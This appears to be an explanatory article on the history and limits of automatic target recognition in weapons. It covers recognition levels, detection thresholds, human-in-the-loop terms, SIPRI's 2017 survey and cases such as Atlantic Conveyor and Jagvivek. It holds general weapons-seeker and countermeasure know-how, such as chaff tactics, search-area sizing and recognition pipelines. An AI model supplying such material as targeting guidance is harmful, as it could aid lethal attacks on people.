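# Automatic target acquisition in weapons since the 1970s, and its limits in perception and decision-making

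## What it means for a weapon to acquire a target

Target acquisition means detecting an object, locating it and classifying it well enough to aim a weapon at it. Soldiers have always done this by eye, later with the help of binoculars, radar screens and night-vision goggles. Since the 1970s some weapons have done it with their own sensors and computers. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns sensor data to a target type without a person judging the data. It can run on a ship or vehicle, where it marks targets on an operator's screen, or in a munition's seeker, the sensor and processor that find and follow a target. Homing missiles, which steer towards one kind of signal such as heat or a radar echo, are the simplest case.

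In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that studies conflict and arms control, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) concluded that automatic target recognition (ATR) systems "still have limited perceptual and decision-making intelligence". Software could overcome the limit in perception without overcoming the limit in decision-making. For example, it might tell a tank from a truck in fog every time and still be unable to work out whether anyone should attack the tank.

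### From a warm patch to an attack

Suppose a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat instead of light, points across a meadow at a tank parked against a treeline. Software first removes noise from the picture, corrects dead pixels and steadies the frame. It then searches the picture, usually with a pipeline of tests, as Dudgeon and Lacoss explained in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993). A quick, simple test runs over the whole image and rules out nearly all of it. Slower, more exacting tests then run on the few patches that remain.

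Detection is a quick test that shows only that something at a given spot stands out from the background. Engineers call a detection a false alarm when there is no target at that spot.

US Army researchers distinguish three further levels, which Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) define using vehicles in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*. Classification determines whether the object has tracks or wheels. Recognition determines the type of tracked vehicle, such as a tank or an armoured personnel carrier. Identification determines the exact model. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the example of distinguishing an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. It also describes a level beyond identification, "fingerprinting", in which the system must pick out one individual vehicle, such as the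 car someone used to plant a roadside bomb.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Dudgeon and Lacoss complained that engineers treated classification, recognition and identification as synonyms, and that even the line between detection and recognition was ill defined. A brochure's claim that a system can "identify" tanks may therefore mean anything from distinguishing tracked vehicles from wheeled ones to naming the tank's model.

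Tracking connects the patch in one frame with the patch in the next. It gives the target's position and speed over time, which a weapon needs if the tank drives off before the munition arrives. Tracking is also the basis of terminal guidance, which automatically steers a munition in the last part of its flight towards a target that a person has already chosen.

The next step is target selection. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines this as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement (DoD, 2023). Selection adds a choice between possible targets, such as one tank rather than the one behind it. Engagement is the attack itself, and the engagement decision is the decision to attack a particular object or person at a particular time.

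A machine can go through this whole chain without any information about who is in the vehicle. Detection, classification, recognition, identification and tracking all work from the outside. The crew may be asleep or trying to surrender, or the tank may have changed hands the day before, and the thermal image will look much the same. Identifying the model does not establish whose tank it is, since opposing armies may own the same one. Software can also perform the last two steps by ranking the tanks it has found according to a rule, such as "nearest first", and firing at the top of the list. But at these steps a person would want to know about the crew and anyone standing nearby, and the law of war makes both relevant. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could assess neither. The one exception they knew of was the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun since retired, which could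 detect raised arms as a sign of surrender.

Under the DoD directive, a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, prioritize selected ones, time the shot and home in, and still count as "semi-autonomous", so long as an operator chose the individual target or the specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a munition to look for T-72s in a certain valley has chosen only a type of target and a search area (the area within which a weapon is allowed to look for targets). Under the directive's definition, the munition selects the target when it finds a T-72.

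### Signatures, clutter and the library

Recognition depends on a signature, a measurable pattern used to identify a target, such as its radar echo, heat, sound or shape. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, automatic target recognition (ATR) software often identifies tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by the noise they make. Engineers collect these signatures beforehand in a library of target types. In use, the software compares the sensor's measurements with the library to determine whether the object matches a stored entry.

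The most literal way to compare is to lay a stored picture, or template, over the patch of image and measure the difference. Another is to reduce the patch to a few numbers. Ratches and colleagues recount that early Army systems used the length of the outline, the ratio of height to length and the ratio of area to perimeter. The numbers define a point in a space with one axis for each measurement. If the developers chose their measurements well, tanks fall in one region and bushes in another, and the software only has to check which region a new point lies in. The early developers chose largely by intuition, and performance dropped when new targets or new conditions appeared.

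One tank has a great many signatures. Dudgeon and Lacoss point out that it can be hotter or colder than the ground around it, that it has one shape from the side and another from the front, and that its turret turns and its gun barrel goes up and down. Ratches adds whether it is moving, whether it has just fired and whether it has been out in the rain. The heat problem is easy to put in figures. Army researchers measure contrast as

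$$C = \frac{I_t - I_b}{I_b}$$

where $I_t$ is the brightness of the target in the image and $I_b$ the average brightness of the background. A tank warmer than the meadow has positive contrast and a colder one has negative contrast. A tank that goes from one to the other over a night must pass through zero on the way, and around that time its outline fades into the grass.

Developers have to state the operating conditions for a recogniser, meaning the angles, backgrounds, weather and target variants for which they have tested it or expect to use it. If its library of target signatures covers a T-72 only from the side in summer, the software may fail to recognise the same tank from the front under a camouflage net. If the library has no entry for a vehicle, the software can only reject the vehicle or mistake it for something else. Boulanin and Verbruggen stress that the automatic target recognition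 software they studied could not learn new signatures once deployed.

Clutter is everything in the sensor's view that is not a target but can look like one, such as rocks, bushes, barns and parked lorries. It differs from noise, which comes from the sensor's electronics and the calculations. What counts as clutter depends on the target. Ratches notes that a scene that confuses a search for vehicles is not the same as one that confuses a search for people.

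Nobody had a good way to measure clutter. In 1997 Ratches and colleagues reported that trained observers graded scenes as low, medium or high clutter, and that attempts to quantify the difficulty had failed. In 2011 Ratches still listed a reliable clutter measure among the field's greatest unmet challenges. So a finding that a recogniser "works in low clutter" may be true, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether the next battlefield will count as low clutter.

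### How much detail a person needs

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, estimated how good a picture a human observer needs at each level, and engineers still use his answer as a rule of thumb. He related the target to a pattern of alternating dark and light bars and asked how many pairs of dark and light bars, called cycles or line pairs, an observer could just make out across the target.

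*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) traces the later history of Johnson's numbers. The table gives the number of cycles across the target at which a group of observers has a 50 per cent chance of success, first in Johnson's version and then in ACQUIRE, a US model from 1990. ACQUIRE redefined some of the levels and measures the target in two dimensions.

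| Level | Johnson, 1958 | ACQUIRE, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Orientation (which way it faces) | 1.4 | – |
| Classification | – | 1.5 |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Identification | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Sources differ even on Johnson's original figures. Ratches and colleagues put his threshold for identification at eight line pairs, slightly above the range of 6.4 plus or minus 1.5 that Sjaardema and colleagues report.

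The number of cycles across a vehicle is inversely proportional to its distance. If a camera puts one cycle across a tank at 6.4 kilometres, it puts 6.4 cycles across it at one kilometre, ignoring haze. An observer using this camera can therefore expect an even chance of noticing that something is there at more than six times the distance at which he has an even chance of naming the model.

A later formula, which Johnson helped to develop in the 1970s, covers the cases between. With $N$ cycles across the target, and $N_{50}$ as the number needed for a 50 per cent chance, the probability that an observer with unlimited time succeeds is

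$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^{E}}{1 + (N/N_{50})^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}$$

With four cycles across the tank, Johnson's thresholds make detection almost certain and give a 50 per cent chance of recognition. For identification, the ratio is 4 divided by 6.4, or 0.625, which gives a chance of about 19 per cent. An observer would see a vehicle and may well be right that it is a tank, but would usually be wrong or unsure about which type of tank.

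Johnson knew that his figures would vary with the viewing angle and the equipment, and later experiments produced substantially different ones. In a 1983 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, the requirement for detection rose from 0.5 cycles in low clutter to 2.5 in high clutter. In another, from 1969, individual observers trying to recognise letters and other symbols scored between 50 and 97 per cent. A more basic limit is that designers can use the criteria only to judge whether an image holds enough detail for a human observer, so software that matches stored patterns may still fail on an image that any gunner could read.

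### Missed targets and false alarms

Matches are rarely exact, so the software scores each patch of the image by how closely it resembles a target, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be for the system to report a target. For example, an area might contain 10 tanks and 1,000 other objects that resemble tanks, such as boulders, sheds and farm machinery. The software scores every object from 0 to 100. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

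| Score needed for a report | Tanks reported | Tanks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 95 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

With the threshold at 50, the system finds nearly every tank, but 50 of its 59 reports are wrong. At 95, three in four reports are right, but it misses most of the tanks. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, developers need a better sensor or a better method of comparison, so that the scores of tanks and boulders differ more.

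Engineers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to plot the share of targets detected against the number of false alarms as the threshold changes. The higher the curve and the further to the left, the better the recogniser. Ratches warns that each curve applies only to one processor, one scene, one set of training images and one set of test images. Changing the background or the condition of the target changes the curve, a problem he calls "the bane of the ATR technology". A figure such as "90 per cent detection" therefore means very little without the corresponding false-alarm rate and a description of the scenes used to measure both.

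The right threshold depends on what happens after a report. If an operator checks each one, a false alarm wastes time, and Ratches describes levels of false alarm in ground combat at which operators would switch the system off. A crew that fires at a boulder also gives away its position. If the report triggers a warhead directly, a false alarm may destroy something that is not a target. According to Ratches, most of the algorithms that had been tested in laboratories by 2011 were set to a tolerable number of false alarms, and the detection rate followed from that setting. People therefore decide how much error is acceptable long before the munition is used.

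### In, on and out of the loop

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the role of people during an attack using terms from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving or supervising it. Human Rights Watch also treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference, for example because the operator has no real chance to step in.

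These terms describe how an armed force uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The article calls the meaning of "autonomous weapon" unsettled and reports that a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09.

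The terms also leave out the choices people make beforehand when they fill the target library, set the match threshold and draw the search area. These choices restrict a munition even when no human is in the loop, but how much they restrict it depends on the place. An instruction to attack anything that matches a tank is much narrower in an empty desert than on a road where both sides are driving tanks.

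### SIPRI's verdict of 2017

In their 2017 report for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that automatic target recognition (ATR) software has looked for signatures defined in advance by people ever since engineers invented it in the 1970s. In most cases it could recognise only large, well-defined military objects. Sentry guns were the only weapons that used it against people, and they could detect a person but not tell a soldier from a civilian. Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that performance fell quickly as scenes became more cluttered and the weather got worse. They blamed a shortage of training and testing data, much of it secret, and the unpredictability of machine learning, which had not got beyond experimental research in ATR by 2017. When SIPRI launched the report, Verbruggen concluded that, given these limits, people had to remain the "arbiter of targeting decisions on the battlefield".

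The verdict rested on a dataset of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed, of which at least 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting. In 50 of these 154, automatic target recognition served as a decision aid and a person decided whether to attack. Another 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and most of these protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, under human supervision. For 31, mainly air defence systems, the researchers could not establish whether the system could attack on its own. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, of which 23 were unarmed and one may or may not have been armed.

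Excluding surveillance systems, the survey covers 130 systems. The share that could attack without direct human involvement is between 38 per cent, if none of the unclear cases could, and 62 per cent, if all of them could. The researchers worked from open sources, including press releases and YouTube videos, and they say that many systems were hard to verify.

A bigger gap is that the dataset deliberately left out guided munitions, including cruise missiles and torpedoes, because mapping them would have required a separate study. Boulanin and Verbruggen also doubted that most of these count as autonomous, since a person assigns the target before launch. The counts therefore exclude the class of weapon in which automatic seekers have the longest history. The omission also casts doubt on one of the main findings, that the only offensive weapons known to acquire and engage targets autonomously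 were loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before they attack. The dataset held four such munitions in service, all Israeli. But the report's chapter on guided munitions describes a British missile already in service, the Dual-Mode Brimstone, that searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attacks those it finds.

There is less evidence on clutter and weather than SIPRI's confident wording suggests. Boulanin and Verbruggen's statement about performance in 2017 relies on one source, a 2011 review by Ratches, an experienced insider. Ratches found useful performance in low clutter and an unacceptable number of false alarms in medium to high clutter, but he says much less about weather. He also concentrated on the hardest case, sensors on the ground looking for vehicles on the ground. He reported somewhat better results from the air, where clutter interferes less and distance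 is easier to estimate. He wrote that he could not give precise figures for the state of the art in an unclassified paper.

These points don't make the verdict wrong, but they affect what evidence would count against it. Recognisers would refute the claim about perception if they stayed accurate in heavy clutter, in bad weather and on target variants missing from their training data, with a false-alarm rate that armed forces could accept. Better recognition alone would not refute the claim about decision-making, because correctly identifying a tank is not in itself a reason to attack it.

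## Missiles, mines and guns that search for one signature, 1970s and 1980s

Guided munitions, which SIPRI's dataset left out, were the first weapons to find targets with their own sensors. In 1943 Germany and the United States introduced torpedoes that steered towards propeller noise. Allied escort ships soon towed noisemakers to draw the German torpedoes away. In a survey covered in Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, the researcher Heather Roff found that homing was the earliest of the targeting technologies, and that opponents can fool it because it is so well known and widespread.

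The weapons of the 1970s and 1980s worked the same way as earlier ones but had better electronics. Most searched for a single signature, such as a large radar echo or the sound of a submarine. Some guns did too. The American Phalanx, which the Royal Navy mounted on two carriers in 1982, uses radar to find objects flying fast towards the ship.

### How a missile finds a ship

In 1967 an Egyptian patrol boat sank the Israeli destroyer *Elath* with a cruise missile, and the US Navy began to take anti-ship missiles seriously. The result was Harpoon, a missile that became operational in 1977 (Hatch, Luber and Walker, 1992, *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*). The French Exocet works in much the same way.

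A Harpoon attack starts with a radar contact or a report from another ship or aircraft. Before launch, the crew select an aim point, a search pattern, a route and a style of final approach. After launch, they have no further part in the attack. The missile flies low over the sea with its seeker switched off, navigating with its own instruments. Near the aim point, the seeker switches on, sends out radar pulses and searches the echoes for a ship. When it detects one, it locks on, tracking that echo in preference to others, and the missile homes on it.

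The crew do decide how much sea the seeker will search. According to the reference page *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, they can set the radar to switch on close to the target's expected position or further away. Switching on late gives the enemy less chance to deceive the seeker, but the crew need to know the target's position more precisely. If they know only its direction, they can launch the missile along that bearing, and it may pass several ships before it reaches the right one.

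A person chooses a ship, but the missile receives only a position and search instructions. The attack works as intended if the echo the seeker finds there comes from the chosen ship. Directive 3000.09 treats missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the crew selected.

Both waves and ships reflect radar, so the developers had to learn how the sea would appear on a seeker's radar. Around 1970, engineers from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory installed experimental radars in a Second World War B-25 bomber and flew it as low as 50 feet above the water. They recorded echoes from the sea and from ships, and used the recordings to compare designs. A radar that kept changing its frequency soon proved effective, because echoes from waves fluctuate as the frequency changes and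 a processor can smooth out the fluctuations by averaging many pulses. The engineers also displayed the seeker's aim point on a television monitor, which convinced sceptics in the Defense Department.

The laboratory then spent years trying to fool the seeker and helping the manufacturers improve it. It had to build its own jamming simulators because its surveys suggested that the equipment then in use would have no effect on Harpoon. Hatch and colleagues, who worked at the laboratory, credit this work for the missile's "formidable capability" against countermeasures. They give no figures for how often the seeker picked the wrong object.

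### Listening for submarines and radars

The US Navy's CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo") mine, in service from 1979, applied the same idea to sound. It was moored in deep water, where it listened for submarines, and was designed to ignore surface ships. When its processor classified a sound as a submarine within range, the mine released a torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar and homed on it.

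No human took part in the decision to attack; people had made their choices when they laid the mine, perhaps months earlier. The safety of friendly and neutral submarine crews depended heavily on where the Navy laid the mines and whom it warned.

Anti-radiation missiles home on the emissions of a radar, usually one that directs anti-aircraft weapons. The radar broadcasts its own signature, and the frequency and pattern of its pulses often reveal its type. In 1982 British Vulcan bombers fired American Shrike missiles at Argentine radars near Port Stanley "with some success", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's white paper on the lessons of the war, *The Falklands Campaign* (1982).

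Radar crews could counter this method by switching off their radar, which left a Shrike with no signal to follow. Later missiles stored the radar's last known position, and the British ALARM could climb and hang from a parachute until the radar came back on.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition developed in the 1980s, can wait much longer. It flies to an area, circles there for hours and dives on a radar whose emissions match an entry in its library. A crew may survive by keeping its radar off, but then it can't direct its anti-aircraft weapons, which may be all the attacker wants.

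The officer who launches a Harpoon usually has a particular ship in mind. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that with a Harpy, as with the munition sent to look for T-72s, the officer sets only a type of target, a search area and a loitering time. There may be no radar in the area, and the Harpy's individual target depends on which crew switches its radar on.

Radar emissions don't show whether the antenna stands in an empty field or next to a block of flats. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) describes a later version, the Mini Harpy of 2019, which adds a camera to the radiation detector. An operator watches the video, approves the strike and can stop it until the last moment. The manufacturer also offers a "fully autonomous" option. Kayser thinks this most likely means that the munition attacks without approval, though the company's material is unclear.

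### Why the method worked

A warship is a large metal object full of flat surfaces and corners, which send a strong echo back to a radar. Submarines also stand out, at least while they are making noise, as do radar stations while they are transmitting. Their surroundings also made these targets easier to detect. Kayser points out that developers first applied autonomous targeting mostly at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are more uniform and contain fewer other objects. He gives landmines as an exception. They also use a sensor to trigger an attack, but on ground where civilians live and walk, and they have caused serious humanitarian problems.

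The Navy's modifications to Harpoon show how much the background mattered. After losing an aircraft over Lebanon in 1984, the Navy wanted a long-range missile that could hit targets on land. Its engineers replaced the Harpoon's radar seeker with a heat-sensing camera and added a two-way radio link so that a person could take part in the final attack. Hatch and colleagues don't say that the radar seeker would have failed on land, but the Navy chose a camera with a person watching over a proven automatic seeker for targets among buildings and hills.

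The third advantage was the small search area. A seeker searching only a few square miles will often find just one ship there. People kept the area small by locating the target before launch and firing soon afterwards. Three cases from the 1980s show what happened when the signature, the background or the search area was less favourable.

### *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible*. The missiles hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores for the British forces. Twelve people died. Peter Blaker, a defence minister, gave the official explanation to Parliament (Hansard, 1983). He said that the ships had fired chaff and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship", then locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor*,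 which was at the edge of their search area.

Chaff is a cloud of thin metal-coated fibres that reflect radar. A ship can fire it early and off to one side, so that the seeker finds a large false target when it switches on. It can also fire chaff close by after the seeker has locked on, so that the seeker may follow the cloud as the ship moves away.

In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), who had served on the ship as an officer, reconstructs the attack from ships' logs, the official inquiry's report and witnesses' letters. By his account, Argentine forces estimated the carriers' position by tracking British jets on radar as they flew home. The pilots flew low and climbed twice to use their own radars, which showed one small ship with two large ones behind it. They picked the largest echo, which was probably *Hermes*, released the missiles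 from within 30 miles and turned away. They never identified their target by sight.

The missiles covered about ten miles a minute. The frigate *Ambuscade* fired three rounds of chaff, and *Hermes* also fired chaff. Brooks thinks the seekers, which switched on about five miles from the expected position of *Hermes*, briefly locked on to one of the chaff clouds, lost it and searched again. *Hermes* had turned her bow towards the missiles to present a small echo, but *Atlantic Conveyor* was nearly side-on and presented a large one. *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff launchers because there had been no time to fit them.

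She was side-on because of an order from the flagship, *Hermes*. The plan had been for her to turn her stern to the missiles by steering 130 degrees, but the order was to turn to port on to 040 degrees. Brooks suspects that someone garbled an order to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have taken her from her existing course of 170 degrees to 130. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, told Brooks that he would never have authorised turning the ship into danger. But Woodward had written in his war diary that using merchant ships as "spare targets" was "probably not such a good idea" unless they had chaff.

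Accounts differ on which ship the pilots targeted. Woodward thought they had probably fired at *Ambuscade*, the first warship they found. A secret briefing for the prime minister placed the frigate *Brilliant* between *Hermes* and the missiles, whereas Brooks's witnesses put her five miles away to the southeast. Brooks's reconstruction uses more evidence than either account, though some of it is memories recorded 30 or more years later. The garbled order is his inference, and no witness confirms it.

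The different accounts agree on what the seekers did. Chaff affected the search, and the missiles then found a real ship of roughly the expected size. The seekers had correctly distinguished a ship from the sea and the clouds of chaff, but they could not distinguish an aircraft carrier from a container ship. The pilots could not do that with any certainty either, from two quick looks on radar. Firing at the largest echo was a human choice, as was the British decision to keep an undefended merchant ship close to the carriers.

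Argentina fired all five of its air-launched Exocets. One hit the destroyer *Sheffield* on 4 May and two hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, but none hit a carrier. On 30 May the last missile detected the frigate *Avenger* instead of a carrier, followed a cloud of chaff and fell into the sea, according to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that chaff had worked, and planned to buy a new missile, Sea Eagle, that would be "more discriminating" than Exocet.

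### *Jagvivek*, 1988

In December 1988 a US Navy jet from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon missile with no explosive warhead at an old ship on a practice range northwest of Kauai, in Hawaii. The missile instead hit the *Jagvivek*, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed a crew member. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*, the Navy said the guidance system had locked on to the freighter, and that the freighter was not supposed to be on the range.

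There was no enemy, and the reports mention no chaff or jamming. The seeker found a ship, as had happened at the Falklands, and could not check whether it was the ship the pilot meant. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy described the problem in terms of where people had fired the missile, saying it had passed "close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" to home in on it instead of the target. A spokesman added that the aircraft had fired from beyond visual range of both ships.

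Accounts of what happened before the launch conflicted. The Navy had announced the exercise four days earlier and broadcast warnings by radio. A spokesman said that crews normally searched thoroughly for other ships before firing, and that he would find it difficult to believe they had not done so this time. But the freighter's captain said the range had given him a course to steer and told him he was clear of the area. The missile hit his ship 40 minutes later.

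These statements date from the first days after the accident, before the Navy had finished its inquiry, so they can't settle who was at fault. If the captain was right, the people running the range knew about the ship but misjudged its position. If the Navy was right, the ship had entered closed waters and the search beforehand had missed it. In both versions, other ships were safe only if people kept the area empty, because the seeker could not reject a freighter.

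### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy also wanted to attack ships from much further away, so it put an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It had a range of several hundred miles and a radar seeker much like Harpoon's. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile flew towards the target's expected position and then weaved from side to side, checking for signals from the target's radar and searching with its own.

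The difficulty was that ships move. If a ship travels at speed $v$ in an unknown direction for time $t$, it can be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

so doubling the time makes the area four times as large. The table applies this to a ship moving at 35 miles an hour. The distances and speeds are rounded examples, and each case assumes that the ship's original position was exactly right.

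| Missile | Distance and speed | Time since the ship's position was known | Area where the ship could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exocet | 25 miles at 600 mph | 2.5 minutes | 7 square miles |
| Harpoon | 65 miles at 684 mph | 6 minutes | 35 square miles |
| Tomahawk | 250 miles at 500 mph | 30 minutes | 960 square miles |
| Tomahawk, using a report one hour old | 250 miles at 500 mph | 90 minutes | 8,700 square miles |

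A larger circle is also likely to contain more fishing boats, freighters and friendly warships, so a seeker that is adequate at 25 miles can be dangerous at 250 miles.

The Navy knew this, and in a series of exercises called Outlaw Shark it combined reports of ships' positions from many sources and simulated launches in the Mediterranean. Hatch and colleagues write that the exercises showed that such targeting was feasible. A manual written to support the exercises explained how the age and accuracy of the reports affected an attack, and described search patterns for the missile for the first time. But simulated launches can't show how often a real seeker would lock on to the wrong ship.

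The missile was in service only briefly. Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*, an enthusiasts' page, gives 1994 as the year of withdrawal. According to a 2016 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's flight.

Technical trouble may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. By 1991 the Soviet threat had faded, and the Navy's leaders wrote that they were no longer tied to planning for a global war at sea. A long-range missile for sinking Soviet warships would have been less useful even with a perfect seeker. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence about machine perception than the two accidents. It still suggests that the Navy could not supply the current target positions such a seeker needs, or no longer saw enough reason to.

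The land-attack Tomahawk, which remained in service, navigated to fixed targets by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map. Even this could fail badly when two places had similar terrain. Before the first test flights, over New England in 1973, the developer estimated the chance of a false match on one map at four in a million. William Spohn of the Applied Physics Laboratory simulated flights along many possible paths, found that some of the height profiles resembled each other and put the chance at about 50 per cent. The system failed on the first flight, and on seven of fifteen flights over the next year and a half. The developer had relied on a few general statistics, such as how rough the ground was, which had not revealed the similar profiles.

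### What later seekers add

Engineers have since worked on both parts of the problem. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk’s Chops* describes tests in which another unit tracks the target and sends updated positions to a Tomahawk in flight. This keeps the search area small and leaves the choice of target with people. According to the article, the missile would also need to acquire targets on its own, including any that had moved, to remain relevant.

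The other approach is to measure more than one signature. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which entered American service in 2018, reportedly carries a heat-sensing camera for the final approach and a receiver that detects ships' radar emissions. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says it can find a specified ship within a group and can continue if it loses satellite navigation or contact with its operators. A seeker with a camera can compare ships' outlines, so it might have distinguished *Hermes* from *Atlantic Conveyor* if its library included at least the carrier.

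Some public evidence supports these claims. DARPA, the US military research agency that helped develop the missile, reported that in an August 2013 test the missile flew the first half of its route as planned, switched to its own guidance, and then found and hit a moving, unmanned target ship. In the 1980s, the fleet could not supply good enough target positions for this task. But one flight on a controlled range cannot establish how often the seeker would lock on to the wrong ship in a busy shipping lane.

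## First attempts to recognise vehicles on land, 1970s to mid-1990s

A tank is a harder target for an automatic seeker than a warship because it is smaller, can hide among trees and buildings, and shares the roads with other vehicles of similar size and temperature. NATO armies still wanted to find tanks automatically because they expected to face so many. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, a single front-line battalion might have faced as many as 120 Soviet tanks within thirty minutes.

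More tanks would have followed the first wave to exploit any breakthrough. The only non-nuclear way to attack them in 1981 was to fly aircraft through Soviet air defences, according to GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), a study by the US Congress's auditors. DARPA had started Assault Breaker in 1978 to try to attack the tanks with missiles instead.

### Assault Breaker

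Each missile would carry a load of submunitions, small munitions that could find tanks by themselves. In the planned sequence GAO describes, an aircraft stays on NATO's side of the front and watches the roads beyond it by radar. A ground station processes the radar data and picks out possible targets, and a commander decides whether to attack. The radar then tracks both the vehicles and the missile and sends the missile corrections. The missile releases its submunitions above the vehicles, and they search for targets, fly to them and detonate.

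The commander therefore chose a group of vehicles, and the submunitions selected individual targets within it. But the commander would have known little about the group. The developers had not designed the test radar to distinguish armoured vehicles from less valuable ones, so a commander could easily have wasted a missile on a column of trucks. Defence officials thought the radar might need to make this distinction for the system to be worth its cost, which early estimates put at $5.3 billion.

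DARPA tried two kinds of submunition. One, Skeet, used an infrared sensor to look for a hot engine compartment and fired a metal slug down into it. The other was larger and much more expensive, searched a wider area and steered itself into the tank. Both attacked from above, where a tank's armour is thin.

*Technology Issues*, a report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), lists the results of 14 flight tests. Five of the flights tested whether submunitions could find a target and lock on to it. The submunitions did so in three flights and went on to attack a target successfully in two. In one of those two, five submunitions hit five parked tanks. None of the 14 flights tested an attack on moving vehicles, although the programme's purpose was to attack them.

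The tests were also easy, because the weather was clear, there was little clutter, and the testers had made some targets artificially hotter. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that Soviet vehicles were generally harder to detect than American ones, and that fog, rain and vegetation were more common on a European battlefield than on American test ranges. The flights showed that the parts could work together, but gave little idea of how often a submunition would find a tank in European weather and vegetation.

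According to DARPA's short official history, *Assault Breaker*, the programme laid the foundation for successful weapons including the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile. People on the ground and in the aircraft interpreted the JSTARS radar picture, and the first ATACMS missiles scattered unguided bomblets, so neither system depended on a machine recognising a tank.

### The classical recognition chain

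Computer scientists were working on the recognition problem at the same time, mostly with infrared cameras. Bhanu (1986) surveyed their methods in *Automatic Target Recognition* and found that most followed the same steps. The software cleans up the image, detects a region that may hold a target, separates the object from its background, computes measurements called features, and uses them to classify the object.

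Suppose an infrared camera shows a warm, roughly rectangular patch in a cool meadow. It could be a tank, a truck or a rock that has been in the sun all day. In this invented example, the patch fits in a box 14 pixels long and 5 high and fills 54 of its 70 pixels. The patch's brightness is 130, and the meadow's is 100.

A common way to detect vehicles was to slide a small window across the image and compare the average brightness inside it with the average in a frame around it. Suppose an object has an average brightness of 123 against a background of 100. When the window fits the object exactly, the difference is 23, and a system that reports any difference above 15 marks the spot. To make the window about the right size, the software needs the distance to the object. If it assumes half the true distance, it makes the window twice as long and twice as high. The average inside then drops to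 106, only 6 above the frame, and the system misses the object. A laser can measure the distance, which an infrared camera can't do directly, but the enemy may notice the beam.

The next step is segmentation, in which the software has to find the object's outline. A simple rule is to keep every pixel brighter than 115, halfway between the brightness of the patch and that of the meadow. This recovers the whole shape.

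The software computes an object's ratio of length to height and the share of the box around it that the object fills. It then classifies the object by finding the stored object with the most similar values.

| Object | Length divided by height | Share of box filled |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tank, from the side | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Stored truck, from the side | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Stored rock | 1.6 | 0.70 |
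| Warm patch | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| Same patch, with the front of the vehicle cold | 1.6 | 0.75 |

The patch most closely matches the tank. But if the front of the tank has cooled to the temperature of the meadow while the engine at the back is still warm, segmentation keeps only the back, a shape 8 pixels long and 5 high. The classifier then correctly finds that the rock is the closest match to this shape, so the error comes from the segmentation.

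Bhanu writes that targets with hot and cold parts are common in infrared images. Errors also carry over from one processing step to the next. Later steps cannot recover a target that detection misses, and a bad outline spoils every feature computed from it.

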